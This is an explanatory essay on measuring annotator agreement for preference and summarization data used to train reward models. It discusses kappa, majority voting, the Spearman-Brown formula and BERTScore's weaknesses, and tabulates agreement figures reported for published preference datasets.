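If annotators' tastes are split 80/20 between two outputs, the majority vote of three annotators will favor the more popular output 90% of the time. Majority voting makes the labels more repeatable, but it reduces the minority's share of them from 20% to 10%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, single labels correspond to a score lead of 1.39 for the popular output, and majority labels to a lead of 2.15. A reward model trained on the majority votes would therefore overestimate how many people prefer that output.

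Stiennon and colleagues tested majority voting on part of their training data, where enough comparisons had been labeled by several annotators. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and with another annotator equally often. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers to 77%.

If annotators and researchers are all equally fallible, 72% agreement implies that each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three annotators would then be right 92% of the time. The majority would match a researcher when both are right or both are wrong, which would happen 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). If the disagreement instead came entirely from unclear pairs, everyone would give the same answer on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. The majority would then match a researcher 72% of the time, no more often than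 one annotator does.

As long as the researchers judge like additional annotators, any mixture of obvious, slightly uneven and unclear pairs gives a figure between these two predictions, 72% and 78%. The observed 77% is near the top of that range, which suggests that people leaned one way on most pairs and that few pairs split them evenly.

The result is evidence against a large share of unclear pairs, but it doesn't support much more than that. The two predictions differ by only six percentage points, and similar agreement rates in the same paper have standard errors of two to four points. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which an annotator or researcher expressed indifference, and those are the pairs most likely to be decided at random. Divided taste also predicts 78% if the researchers' tastes are divided in the same way as the annotators', so the result can't show whether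 the annotators in the minority were mistaken.

### The reliability of an average

When annotators give numerical ratings, researchers can average them. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings, where r is the reliability of a single one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.36, averaging the ratings of three annotators gives a reliability of 0.63, and averaging five gives 0.74. Reaching 0.80 takes eight annotators. The formula follows from the intraclass correlation. Averaging three ratings doesn't change the 36% of variation that comes from the items, but it divides the other 64% by three, so the reliability becomes 36 / (36 + 64/3) = 0.63.

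In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on a well-known dataset of 353 word pairs, each rated for similarity by 13 people. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Krippendorff's alpha between the sets was 0.574 when they took one rating per pair from each set, and 0.940 when they averaged all 13, close to the 0.946 the formula predicts. The predictions were also close when they estimated r from only two ratings per pair, so a team can run a small pilot to work out how many annotators it needs.

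Researchers use only the averages from this dataset, so Wong and Paritosh argue that the higher figure is the right one for the data. The lower figure describes the labelling process. They recommend publishing both, partly because some readers may be uneasy about a team that raises reliability by buying more ratings instead of improving its guidelines.

The formula can also be applied to preference pairs, because kappa is closely related to the intraclass correlation. But it then describes the share of votes an output received, such as two out of three, not the majority verdict. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes.

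Kappa between single annotators does not determine how reliable their majority votes are, because that also depends on why they disagree. Suppose two separate panels of three annotators vote on the same pairs, and single annotators have a kappa of 0.36. If the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, the panels' majority votes have a kappa of 0.63. If it comes from unclear pairs, the majority votes still have a kappa of 0.36. When a paper reports a kappa of 0.36 and a model is then trained on majority votes of three, the kappa of those votes could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.63.

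### Nine annotators and one

A recent experiment shows how different the same judgements can look depending on which reliability is reported. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from real conversations with language models, each with two responses. One group read the responses, and another heard them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, and each response received about nine ratings per group.

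| | One rater | About nine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Text | 0.24 | 0.74 |

These are intraclass correlations, and the Spearman-Brown formula converts the left column into the right one almost exactly. The difference between audio and text could easily be due to chance. Broukhim and colleagues use a scale by Koo and Li. *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale* gives its thresholds as below 0.5 for poor, 0.5 to 0.75 for moderate and 0.75 to 0.9 for good. The same audio ratings are therefore "poor" when used singly and "good" when averaged over nine raters. Averaging three or four raters was enough to reach "moderate".

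The averages were much less reliable for judging which response was better. Readers and listeners preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Some of this disagreement must come from near ties, since the two groups matched more often when Broukhim and colleagues counted only clear wins. People may also value different things when reading than when listening, since readers' comments mentioned "detail" more often and listeners' comments mentioned "user" and "help" more often.

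Another likely reason is that the correlations cover all 200 responses together, so they rise when raters agree that one prompt's answers were better than another's. A reward model trained on preference pairs learns only from comparisons within a prompt, and an intraclass correlation of 0.81 across all responses doesn't guarantee that raters reliably agree on which answer to a given prompt is better.

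Broukhim and colleagues also had AI models rate the responses, and the gap between the AI ratings of the two responses predicted where people would agree. On prompts with the widest gaps, a single person's rating matched the full panel's winner 76–78% of the time, compared with 49–52% on prompts with the narrowest gaps. The narrow-gap prompts look very much like the unclear pairs described above, and a kappa calculated over the whole set would hide the difference between the two groups. The researchers suggest spending less on the easy prompts by using two raters where the AI ratings differ widely and three elsewhere.

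### Why no threshold makes data safe for training

More annotators reduce random errors, but they don't remove errors that people share. Reidsma and Carletta simulated why this matters for machine learning. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five true labels, and then introduced errors like those a human annotator might make. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the faulty labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items, once against the faulty labels and once against the true ones. A real project can run only the first test. They repeated the simulation for 200 levels of error, covering kappas from 0 to 1, and for weaker and stronger links between the feature and the true label.

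When the errors were random, the network performed well even at very low kappas, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. Its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the faulty ones, because it sometimes gave the right answer when the test label was wrong.

The results were very different when the simulated annotators overused the rarest label. The network learned this bias along with the real pattern. Because the test labels had the same bias, the network scored better against them than against the truth. When the feature was very strongly linked to the true label, scores were inflated in this way only if kappa was below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong link, this happened at kappas that the field considered tolerable, and with a weak link it could happen above 0.8.

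No single kappa cut-off can guarantee that labels are fit for training. Preference labels with a kappa of 0.36 caused by random slips could do less harm than labels with a kappa of 0.8 from annotators who all favor longer responses. A reward model can average out random slips over many similar pairs, but it can also learn a bias the annotators share, and held-out labels with the same bias will then make it look accurate.

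Artstein and Poesio accept the simulation results but still think agreement matters. In their view, researchers measure reliability to find out whether the labels capture something real, and a model's success at predicting the labels can't establish that, because a network could learn to predict labels that mean very little. This seems right, and it is compatible with Reidsma and Carletta's main advice to spend less effort on the size of the disagreement and more on its form.

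Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking whether disagreement has a pattern by taking only the items on which two annotators disagreed and testing whether one person's labels predict the other's. This test is useless for a choice between two outputs, because whenever two people disagree, one chose A and the other chose B, so each label predicts the other perfectly.

A workable substitute is to compare the disputed pairs with features of the texts. If Ana and Ben disagree on 100 pairs and Ana chose the longer output in 80 of them, their disagreement is clearly not random. But the longer outputs may have been better, and somebody would have to read the disputed pairs to find out.

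## A summarization study that used kappa, BERTScore and reference summaries

Chen and colleagues trained a language model to write better summaries of everyday conversations, using the judgements of only two annotators. The quality of the dataset therefore depended heavily on whether the two understood the task in the same way. The researchers tested this before the main work, using kappa, BERTScore and the dataset's reference summaries.

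### Two annotators and a thousand conversations

Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 conversations from DialogSum, a public dataset of short dialogues with human-written summaries. On average, a dialogue had 9.6 turns and 128 words, and its reference summary had 23 words. The two annotators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, worked a combined 81.5 hours at $25 an hour, for a total of about $2,000.

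For each dialogue, the annotator first highlighted three to eight passages that would help in writing a summary, looking for the speakers' intentions, events or topics, causal links and important emotions. The annotator then compared three pairs of summaries, drawn from four that different language models had written. On each of five dimensions, the annotator chose "A mostly better", "A partially better", "equal", "B partially better" or "B mostly better".

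Under the guidelines, annotators judged coherence by the number and severity of language errors, and accuracy by the number and severity of false statements. For coverage, they counted the events in each summary and considered their importance. For conciseness, they looked mainly at length and penalized information that didn't belong. The overall quality rating took everything into account, with extra weight on coverage and accuracy.

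In the training sessions, the researchers explained the task, went through example dialogues and discussed disagreements with the annotators. After three rounds of training, both annotators compared 150 pairs of summaries from the same 50 dialogues. They then annotated the remaining dialogues independently. The final dataset has 3,000 comparisons for each dimension, and most of them seem to have been judged by only one annotator.

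### Five kappas that cannot be ranked

Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa for each dimension but no raw agreement and no label frequencies, so the margin of error requires an assumption about chance agreement. Five equally common labels would give 0.20. Annotators rarely use all the options equally, so 0.25 is a reasonable guess, and the right-hand column uses it:

| Dimension | Fleiss kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
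|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.381 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| Conciseness | 0.376 | 0.27 to 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 0.373 | 0.27 to 0.48 |
| Overall quality | 0.369 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Coverage | 0.342 | 0.24 to 0.45 |

For overall quality, a kappa of 0.369 would mean that the annotators chose the same option on 53% of pairs (0.25 + 0.369 × 0.75 = 0.527). The standard error is then sqrt(0.527 × 0.473 / 150) / 0.75 = 0.054, and the interval extends about two standard errors either way. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 150 pairs came from only 50 dialogues. If agreement on pairs from the same dialogue had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.50.

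The differences between these kappas are too small to conclude that people agree more about coherence than about coverage. The highest and lowest differ by 0.039, which is less than one standard error. The annotators judged the same pairs on every dimension, so some of the sampling error cancels out when comparing two kappas. Even so, the errors in the two estimates would need a correlation above about 0.93 for a gap this small to be distinguishable from noise.

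The researchers describe the results as "moderate agreement" and cite Landis and Koch, but all five kappas fall in the range that Landis and Koch label "fair", so "moderate" overstates the agreement.

The figure for conciseness is odd because two people who look mainly at length should rarely disagree about which of two short summaries is shorter. But they could easily disagree about whether a five-word difference makes one summary "partially" or "mostly" better, or whether it matters at all. Fleiss' kappa counts each of these mismatches as a complete disagreement, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably about degree.

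The reward model learned only which summary the annotator preferred, and its training formula ignores the strength of the preference, so a kappa based on three labels (A better, equal, B better) would have been more relevant. Suppose the annotators chose A 40% of the time, B 40% and "equal" 20%. The three-label kappa would be 0.26 if none of their mismatches were only about the strength of the preference, and 0.63 if half of them were. The published kappas are compatible with both values. A table showing how often each pair of labels occurred together would have let readers calculate the actual one.

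### How BERTScore compares two texts

Two people's highlights rarely match word for word, so Chen and colleagues used a similarity score to compare them. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed this score, *BERTScore*, to compare a machine's output with a human reference, and researchers later used it to compare annotators.

Older scores are based on how many words or phrases two texts share, so they can badly misjudge whether the texts mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues point out that, given the reference "people like foreign cars", two widely used scores are higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" has a different vector next to "river" than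 next to "loan". Words with similar uses have vectors that point in similar directions. BERTScore measures this similarity with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Suppose one annotator writes "late train" and another writes "train was delayed". The similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | train | was | delayed |
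|---|---|---|---|
| **late** | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **train** | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Each word is paired with its most similar word in the other text:

- Precision averages the best matches for the words of the first text. "Late" matches "delayed" (0.80) and "train" matches "train" (0.95), so precision is 0.875.
- Recall averages the best matches for the words of the second text. These are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.80, so recall is 0.733.
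- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.80.

With two annotators, neither text is the reference. Reversing the order of the two texts swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 is the natural choice for measuring agreement. Researchers can also give rare words more weight, so that a match on "train" counts for more than a match on "was".

BERTScore can theoretically range from −1 to 1, but scores usually fall in a much narrower band. Zhang and colleagues suspect this comes from how vectors are arranged in language models. The matching rule also raises scores because it pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, even when the texts as a whole have little in common. Two unrelated paragraphs will both contain words like "the" and "is", and a longer text offers more possible matches.

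Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling. They paired up random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average score as a baseline:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

After rescaling, an unrelated pair scores about 0 and an identical pair scores 1. This makes the results easier to read without changing their order.

### Why a rescaled score is not a kappa

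Chen and colleagues give the scores for random pairs in footnotes, which makes their BERTScores much easier to interpret:

| Comparison | BERTScore | Random pairs | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's highlights with the other's | 0.865 | 0.573 | 0.68 |
| Highlights with reference summaries | 0.792 | 0.469 | 0.61 |

The 0.68 for highlights and the 0.37 for preferences are not on a common scale, even though the rescaling formula has the same form as kappa. Kappa starts from the share of judgements on which two people gave the same label. BERTScore starts from an average similarity between words, so it doesn't involve a share of highlights on which the annotators agreed. The two figures therefore don't show that the annotators agreed far better on highlights than on preferences.

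The rescaled score is more closely related to Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any measure of distance. If the distance between two texts is 1 minus their BERTScore, the observed distance is 0.135, the distance between random pairs is 0.427, and alpha is 1 − 0.135/0.427 = 0.68. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, examined how alpha behaves when researchers use it this way. One of their datasets consists of English translations of Japanese sentences by crowd workers, several for each sentence. They calculated alpha for the same translations with four text distances:

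| Distance between translations | Alpha |
|---|---|
| GLEU (shared word sequences, adapted to single sentences) | 0.17 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.18 |
| Levenshtein (edits needed to turn one text into the other) | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 |

The annotators are the same in every row. An alpha for free text therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance was used to compute it, and cut-offs such as 0.67 or 0.8 don't apply because they come from sorting texts into categories.

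Braylan and colleagues also object that alpha compares only two averages. They constructed two imaginary datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In one, the distances between annotations of the same item overlap heavily with the distances between random annotations, and in the other they hardly overlap. They propose instead measuring the share of same-item distances so small that a random pair would come that close less than 5% of the time. This share is 0.26 for the first dataset and 0.98 for the second. For the Japanese translations, with BERTScore as the distance, it is 0.90. That is easier to understand than an alpha of 0.45, although this test is easy to pass, since two competent translations of one sentence should resemble each other more than translations of different sentences do.

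For highlights, the choice of random pairs may matter even more. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the two passages in a random pair came from the same conversation. If not, the baseline is too easy to beat, because passages from one conversation share names, a topic and much of their vocabulary. The annotators also highlighted about 60 words per dialogue, or 47% of the text, and two people who each marked half of a conversation at random would overlap a lot. If random highlighting of the same dialogue scored 0.75 (an illustrative figure), the rescaled agreement would be 0.46 instead of 0.68.

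Both annotators marked up the same text, so the researchers could more simply have calculated an ordinary kappa from whether each annotator had highlighted each word. With 47% of words marked, chance agreement would be about 0.50. BERTScore is more useful when people write their own words.

### Two other datasets

In *MAPLE*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) used a different agreement measure for each annotation task. They built a dataset from 152 abstracts of melanoma trials. For each of 16 aspects, such as side effects or funding, an annotator picked the relevant sentences, wrote a short summary and marked the phrases that supported it. A second annotator repeated the work on 20 abstracts. Kappa was 0.80 for the choice of sentences, word overlap was 0.64 for the marked phrases, and rescaled BERTScore was 0.72 for the summaries.

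Chu and colleagues' 0.72 also counts it as perfect agreement when both annotators left an aspect blank because the abstract didn't mention it. The 20 abstracts had room for 320 summaries, and the double-annotated sample contains 239. If both annotators left the other 81 blank, the average for the summaries they actually wrote was about 0.62. Annotators who both recognize that a trial report doesn't name its sponsor do agree, but not about wording. The standard rescaling baseline also comes from random web sentences, which have much less in common than two summaries of melanoma trials.

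In *FREDSum* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2023), annotators summarized French political debates by copying out the most important sentences. Two people's selections from the same debate had an unrescaled BERTScore of 0.95. The researchers also report ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

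The same paper contains a useful baseline, although Rennard and colleagues included it for another purpose. They tested several simple programs against the human selections, and one of these just keeps the longest utterances, whatever they are about:

| Score | Two annotators | Longest utterances compared with an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
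| ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The comparison slightly favors the program, because it was scored against whichever annotator's selection it matched better. Still, a ROUGE-1 of 0.72 between two people is much less impressive when a program that ignores content scores 0.69. With the program's BERTScore of 0.79 as the baseline, the annotators' 0.95 rescales to 0.76, so they did agree on much more than a preference for long speeches. The dialogue study did not compare its highlights with this kind of baseline, a careless selection from the same text.

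### Opposite meanings with similar scores

Even with a baseline for comparison, BERTScore can give a high score to two texts that contradict each other, because it measures how well their words match, and contradictory texts can use nearly the same words.

*FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) gives an example of how BERTScore can miss negation. "The car is not good, it is not fast at all" means roughly the same as "The car is bad, it is slow", but BERTScore rates it as more similar to "The car is good, it is very fast". Those two sentences share their structure and most of their words, and "not" is only one word among many.

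This example is made up, but larger tests suggest the same thing. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several. In one, researchers gradually damaged sentences in different ways. Scores stayed relatively high when sentences were negated but fell with other kinds of damage. The underlying language models have the same problem. When BERT completes a sentence saying what something is, it gives the correct category, but it gives the same answer when the sentence says what the thing is *not*.

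The effect also appears in longer texts. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), researchers put a factual error into every sentence of a set of reference summaries, changing as few words as possible, and BERTScore hardly changed.

Numbers cause similar trouble. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) includes a sentence in which "seven" coworkers became "eight", and its BERTScore rose slightly. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, found a score of 0.97 between two sentences that report a revenue increase of 2% and of 20%. They also compared three versions of one sentence:

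| Sentences compared | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Revenue rose by 3.56% and by 4% | 0.964 |
| Revenue rose by 4% and by 40% | 0.976 |

The second pair is much further apart in meaning but scores higher. BERT's tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", a full stop and "56", so the first pair differs in more pieces. In the second pair, "4" and "40" are single pieces that differ only by a digit.

Numbers affect BERTScore, but the surrounding words affect it more. When Huang and colleagues changed the number in one sentence by various random amounts, the version with the closest number scored higher than the version with the furthest one 92% of the time. When they compared changes across different sentences, the pair with the smaller numerical change scored higher 67% of the time for random changes, and only 48% of the time for edits such as moving a date or adding a zero.

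BERTScore can be high for two texts that contradict each other, and how much this matters depends on what the annotators produced. Chen and colleagues' annotators copied their highlights from a conversation, so they couldn't introduce errors of their own. But speakers contradict each other and change their minds. If one annotator highlights "I can come on Friday" and the other highlights a later "I can't come on Friday", they disagree about the outcome of the conversation, but their BERTScore would still be high. The problem is more likely with written comments, because annotators can give opposite verdicts in nearly the same words, such as "The summary is accurate" and "The summary is not accurate". A high BERTScore between two annotators' comments shows that they wrote about the same things, but it doesn't show whether they agreed.

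### Reference summaries as a second opinion

Two annotators can agree because they share a misunderstanding, so Chen and colleagues also compared the highlights with the reference summaries, which someone else had written. This comparison is a partial check for shared errors. If both annotators had highlighted greetings and small talk, their highlights should have matched the references poorly.

The result, 0.792 against 0.469 for random pairs, makes such a failure unlikely. It shows little else, because the random pairs were again an easy comparison. Each paired a summary with a single utterance, which averages only about 13 words, while the highlights from a dialogue run to about 60. If the researchers scored the highlights together, each word in the summary had many more words it could match. A harder test would compare the summary with the parts of the same dialogue that the annotators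 left unmarked. If those parts matched the summary almost as well, the annotators' selection would have added little.

The comparison also assumes that the references are good, but Stiennon and colleagues' results on news summaries show that they can be poor. On a seven-point scale, their annotators gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 and the reference summary 5.54. Length explained much of the gap, since the three sentences were about 50% longer. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated 5.68 for the opening sentences, still slightly above the reference. Annotators preferred the opening sentences by three points or more in 20 of 143 cases, and preferred the reference by a similar margin in only 7. In those 20 cases, the reference would often have lacked the article's key point, so a comparison with it would have penalized an annotator who marked that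 point correctly.

Later work found the same problem elsewhere. Anghinoni and Sanchez studied a dataset of product reviews with three reference summaries per product. For a pair of children's tights with eight reviews, each of the three leaves out at least one point that more than one reviewer made. The quality of references can also vary within one dataset. Rennard and colleagues had people rate summaries that annotators wrote in three styles for the same 50 debates. Across the styles, average readability ranged from 2.97 to 4.32 out of 5, and informativeness from 3.66 to 4.36. ChatGPT's summaries scored 3.87 for informativeness, above one of the three human styles.

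DialogSum's references may be good, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate them, so their quality remains an assumption. A close match with a poor reference could be a bad sign, because it could mean that the annotators had learned to leave out the same things. The match is also weaker evidence if the researchers used the reference summaries to correct the annotators during training, because the references would then no longer be an independent check.

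Reading the annotations is slower but more informative. Braylan and colleagues describe a common practice of first checking that annotators agree, then examining a sample of the agreed labels to see whether they are what the project needs. Chu and colleagues did something similar by having two reviewers independently rate the annotations of 50 abstracts for completeness and conciseness. The average ratings were above 4.6 out of 5. Because the reviewers judged the annotations directly, these ratings don't depend on the wording of a reference.

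### From the annotations to a trained model

Chen and colleagues used both the highlights and the comparisons to train their summarizer. For the highlights, they added up a summary's similarity to each highlighted passage, then subtracted its similarity to every sentence the annotator had left unmarked. If two annotators disagreed about highlighting a sentence, its similarity was therefore added for one and subtracted for the other. For the comparisons, they trained a reward model that scored each of the five dimensions separately, then summed the scores. They combined the two rewards, giving the comparisons 1.5 times the weight of the highlights, and subtracted a penalty when the summarizer drifted too far from its starting point.

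To test the result, the researchers asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare summaries of 200 new conversations, one from the new system and one from the model it started from. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority preferred the new system's summary in 82% of cases. With 200 conversations, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the result is well above an even split.

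The researchers report an intraclass correlation of 0.693 for these workers but don't say whether it applies to a single worker's ratings or to the average of three workers' ratings. If it applies to the average, the figure for a single worker would be about 0.43. The 82% would still hold because it is based on majority votes, but individual workers would have disagreed about as much as annotators in other preference studies.

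Chen and colleagues also checked how often each score favoured the summary that people preferred:

| Score | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| ROUGE (similarity to the reference summary) | 55.3% |
| Accuracy | 56.8% |
| Conciseness | 59.5% |
| Coherence | 62.4% |
| Coverage | 63.6% |
| Overall quality | 65.5% |
| All five dimensions added together | 69.8% |

Coverage had the lowest kappa of the five dimensions but was the second-best single score for predicting which summary people would choose. These results are compatible, because the kappas were too close to rank and the prediction percentages have their own margins of error. ROUGE's low percentage is another reason for caution about references, since knowing which summary was closer in wording to the reference helped little in predicting people's choices.

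The 69.8% is close to the 72% agreement between annotators in the Reddit project, but it may be less informative than that comparison suggests. The test appears to use the same comparisons in which people chose the new system 82% of the time. If so, always picking the new system would match people's choices 82% of the time, more often than the reward model did. A reward model that favoured the new system on a random 81% of pairs would reach 69.8% without any ability to tell when people preferred the other system. The reward model may well do better than this, but showing it would require pairs in which neither system usually won.

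The most direct evidence about annotator training comes from a smaller experiment. The researchers trained the summarizer on feedback for the same 400 dialogues from three sources: annotators after the training sessions, annotators without extensive training, and a program that imitated human feedback by using the reference summaries. They then measured ROUGE-1 against the references, on a scale from 0 to 100:

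| Source of feedback | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 47.58 |
| Annotators without extensive training | 46.32 |
| Program imitating human feedback | 46.38 |

The starting model scored 47.28. Feedback from untrained annotators lowered the score slightly and did no better than the program's imitation. With trained annotators, the score was 1.26 points higher than with untrained ones. Increasing their feedback from 400 to 1,000 dialogues added another 0.71, so on these figures the training sessions raised the score more than the extra 600 dialogues did.

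The differences are small, though, and the researchers averaged three training runs without reporting how much the runs varied. The score for imitated feedback is identical to the one they list elsewhere for 1,000 dialogues, so it may not be a fair comparison. ROUGE measures similarity to the reference summaries, so if the training sessions taught annotators to highlight what those summaries contain, the score would rise even if readers liked the results no better. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge only the final system, not the versions in this experiment.

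The study gives no kappa or BERTScore from before the training, so it can't show whether the sessions worked by making the annotators agree more. They may have raised agreement a great deal, or they may have improved the annotations in ways that agreement doesn't measure, such as by teaching both annotators to notice causes and emotions. Having the annotators label a second set of 50 dialogues before the first session would have helped distinguish these possibilities, at a cost of perhaps a hundred dollars per annotator.

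## Agreement reported for published preference datasets

The kappas of 0.34 to 0.38 in the dialogue study can't be compared directly with the 0.890 that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports for a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. The Nvidia researchers calculated their figure after discarding the judgements that disagreed most, and they used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement. Published figures also differ in how many people judged each item, how many options they had and how ties were treated.

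### Early results, 2019 to 2022

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI models to summarize texts and to continue stories in a given style. Annotators supplied by Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. For 5% of the questions, five different people each gave an answer, and two of the paper's authors later labelled a sample of 100 of these questions.

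On Reddit summaries, an author and an annotator picked the same summary 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%, so kappa is 0.17. The paper's main text gives 46% for this comparison, but the appendix table lists 46% as the agreement between two annotators. The table is probably right, since it reports each kind of pair separately with a standard error.

Kappa corrects for the number of options, but not for the difficulty of picking the best of four outputs, where the top two tend to be close in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the average gap between the top two is about a third smaller than the average gap between two random outputs.

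The annotators agreed with each other (46%) more than with Ziegler and colleagues (38%). That gap could be due to chance, but the researchers had other reasons to think annotators were applying a different standard. They suspect that some annotators mainly checked whether a summary copied sentences from the post, a quick way to check that it's accurate. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts, and annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written references on 96% of posts. The annotators seem to have agreed with each other because they shared this shortcut.

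In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues kept only annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough in a paid trial, and later dismissed the weakest. When comparing two summaries from the same small model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four points, so the two rates may well be equal. Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

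*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports annotator agreement for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow general requests. The annotators who produced its training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore doesn't seem necessary for high agreement, although the groups may have judged outputs of different difficulty.

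*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's 2022 data on helpful and harmless answers among several projects in which people agreed 60–75% of the time, but gives no separate figure for that dataset.

| Project | Who agreed | Task | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Two annotators | Best of four | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Author and annotator | Best of four | 38% | 0.17 |
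| | Two authors | Best of four | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two annotators | Better of two | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Researcher and annotator | Better of two | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | Better of two | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two training annotators | Comparison of outputs | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out annotators | Comparison of outputs | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Range for several projects | Comparison of outputs | 60–75% | 0.20–0.50 |

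The kappas assume that people chose each position equally often, and those for InstructGPT and Anthropic also assume there were no ties. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons with researchers leave out ties. None of these figures comes from data filtered for agreement. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because people were judging models far weaker than today's.

### Harder pairs, lower agreement

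The same people can agree at very different rates depending on which outputs they compare. When Stiennon and colleagues compared two summaries that one trained model had written for the same post, they agreed with each other about 65% of the time (kappa 0.30). When they used the same criteria to compare a weaker model's summary with the human-written reference, they agreed about 80% of the time (kappa 0.60). Agreement reached about 95% in cases they had discussed with each other.

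Agreement varies by a similar amount across types of request. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four human judgements per pair and compared each annotator with the others. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories. All the annotators had passed a test on pairs with an obvious winner, so the lower figures are unlikely to come from people who couldn't do the task at all.

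A team can therefore raise its agreement figure by choosing easier pairs, such as one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. Such pairs may be less useful for training, because they provide less information about which of two good answers people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the pairs they trained on often came from the same model and were very similar.

### Newer datasets

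Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come from three papers led by Zhilin Wang. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024), annotators rated single responses from 0 to 4. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), annotators compared the same responses in pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* extended the comparisons to programming, science and 13 languages other than English.

Three other projects used small groups of people to check their data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compared chat models trained on open datasets. Jin and colleagues generated Chinese preference data with language models and had three doctoral students judge a sample. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had researchers judge proposals for AI safety research.

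| Dataset | People per item | Figure | Ties | Filtered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | 2 | 72% agreement | Half a point | No |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.465 | Ratings, so no tie option | No |
| | | 0.706, then 0.791 | | Yes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.489 | Not offered | No |
| | | 0.843 | Not offered | Yes |
| | | 0.878 | Near-ties removed | Yes |
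| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Not offered | Yes |
| TaP | 3 | 77–80% agreement | Allowed | No |
| TASTE | 4 | 53% agreement | Left out | No |
| | | 77% agreement | Left out | Yes |

The weighted kappas use squared penalties, so they aren't comparable with the kappas for two-way choices.

### Three ways to count a tie

The 72% agreement in *How Far Can Camels Go?* includes partial credit too. Two annotators compared each pair, and the researchers gave one point if they agreed, half a point if exactly one of them called it a tie, and nothing if they chose opposite winners. If a share t of all labels are ties and the rest divide equally between A and B, the score expected by chance is (1 + t²)/2. With 20% ties, the chance score is 0.52, so 0.72 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42.

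Other rules would give quite different results for the same judgements. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs. They choose the same winner on 50 and opposite winners on 12. Both call a tie on 6, and only one calls a tie on the remaining 32.

| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is a label like any other | 56% | 0.32 |
| Half a point when one person calls a tie | 72% | 0.41 |
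| Leave out any pair with a tie | 81% | 0.61 |

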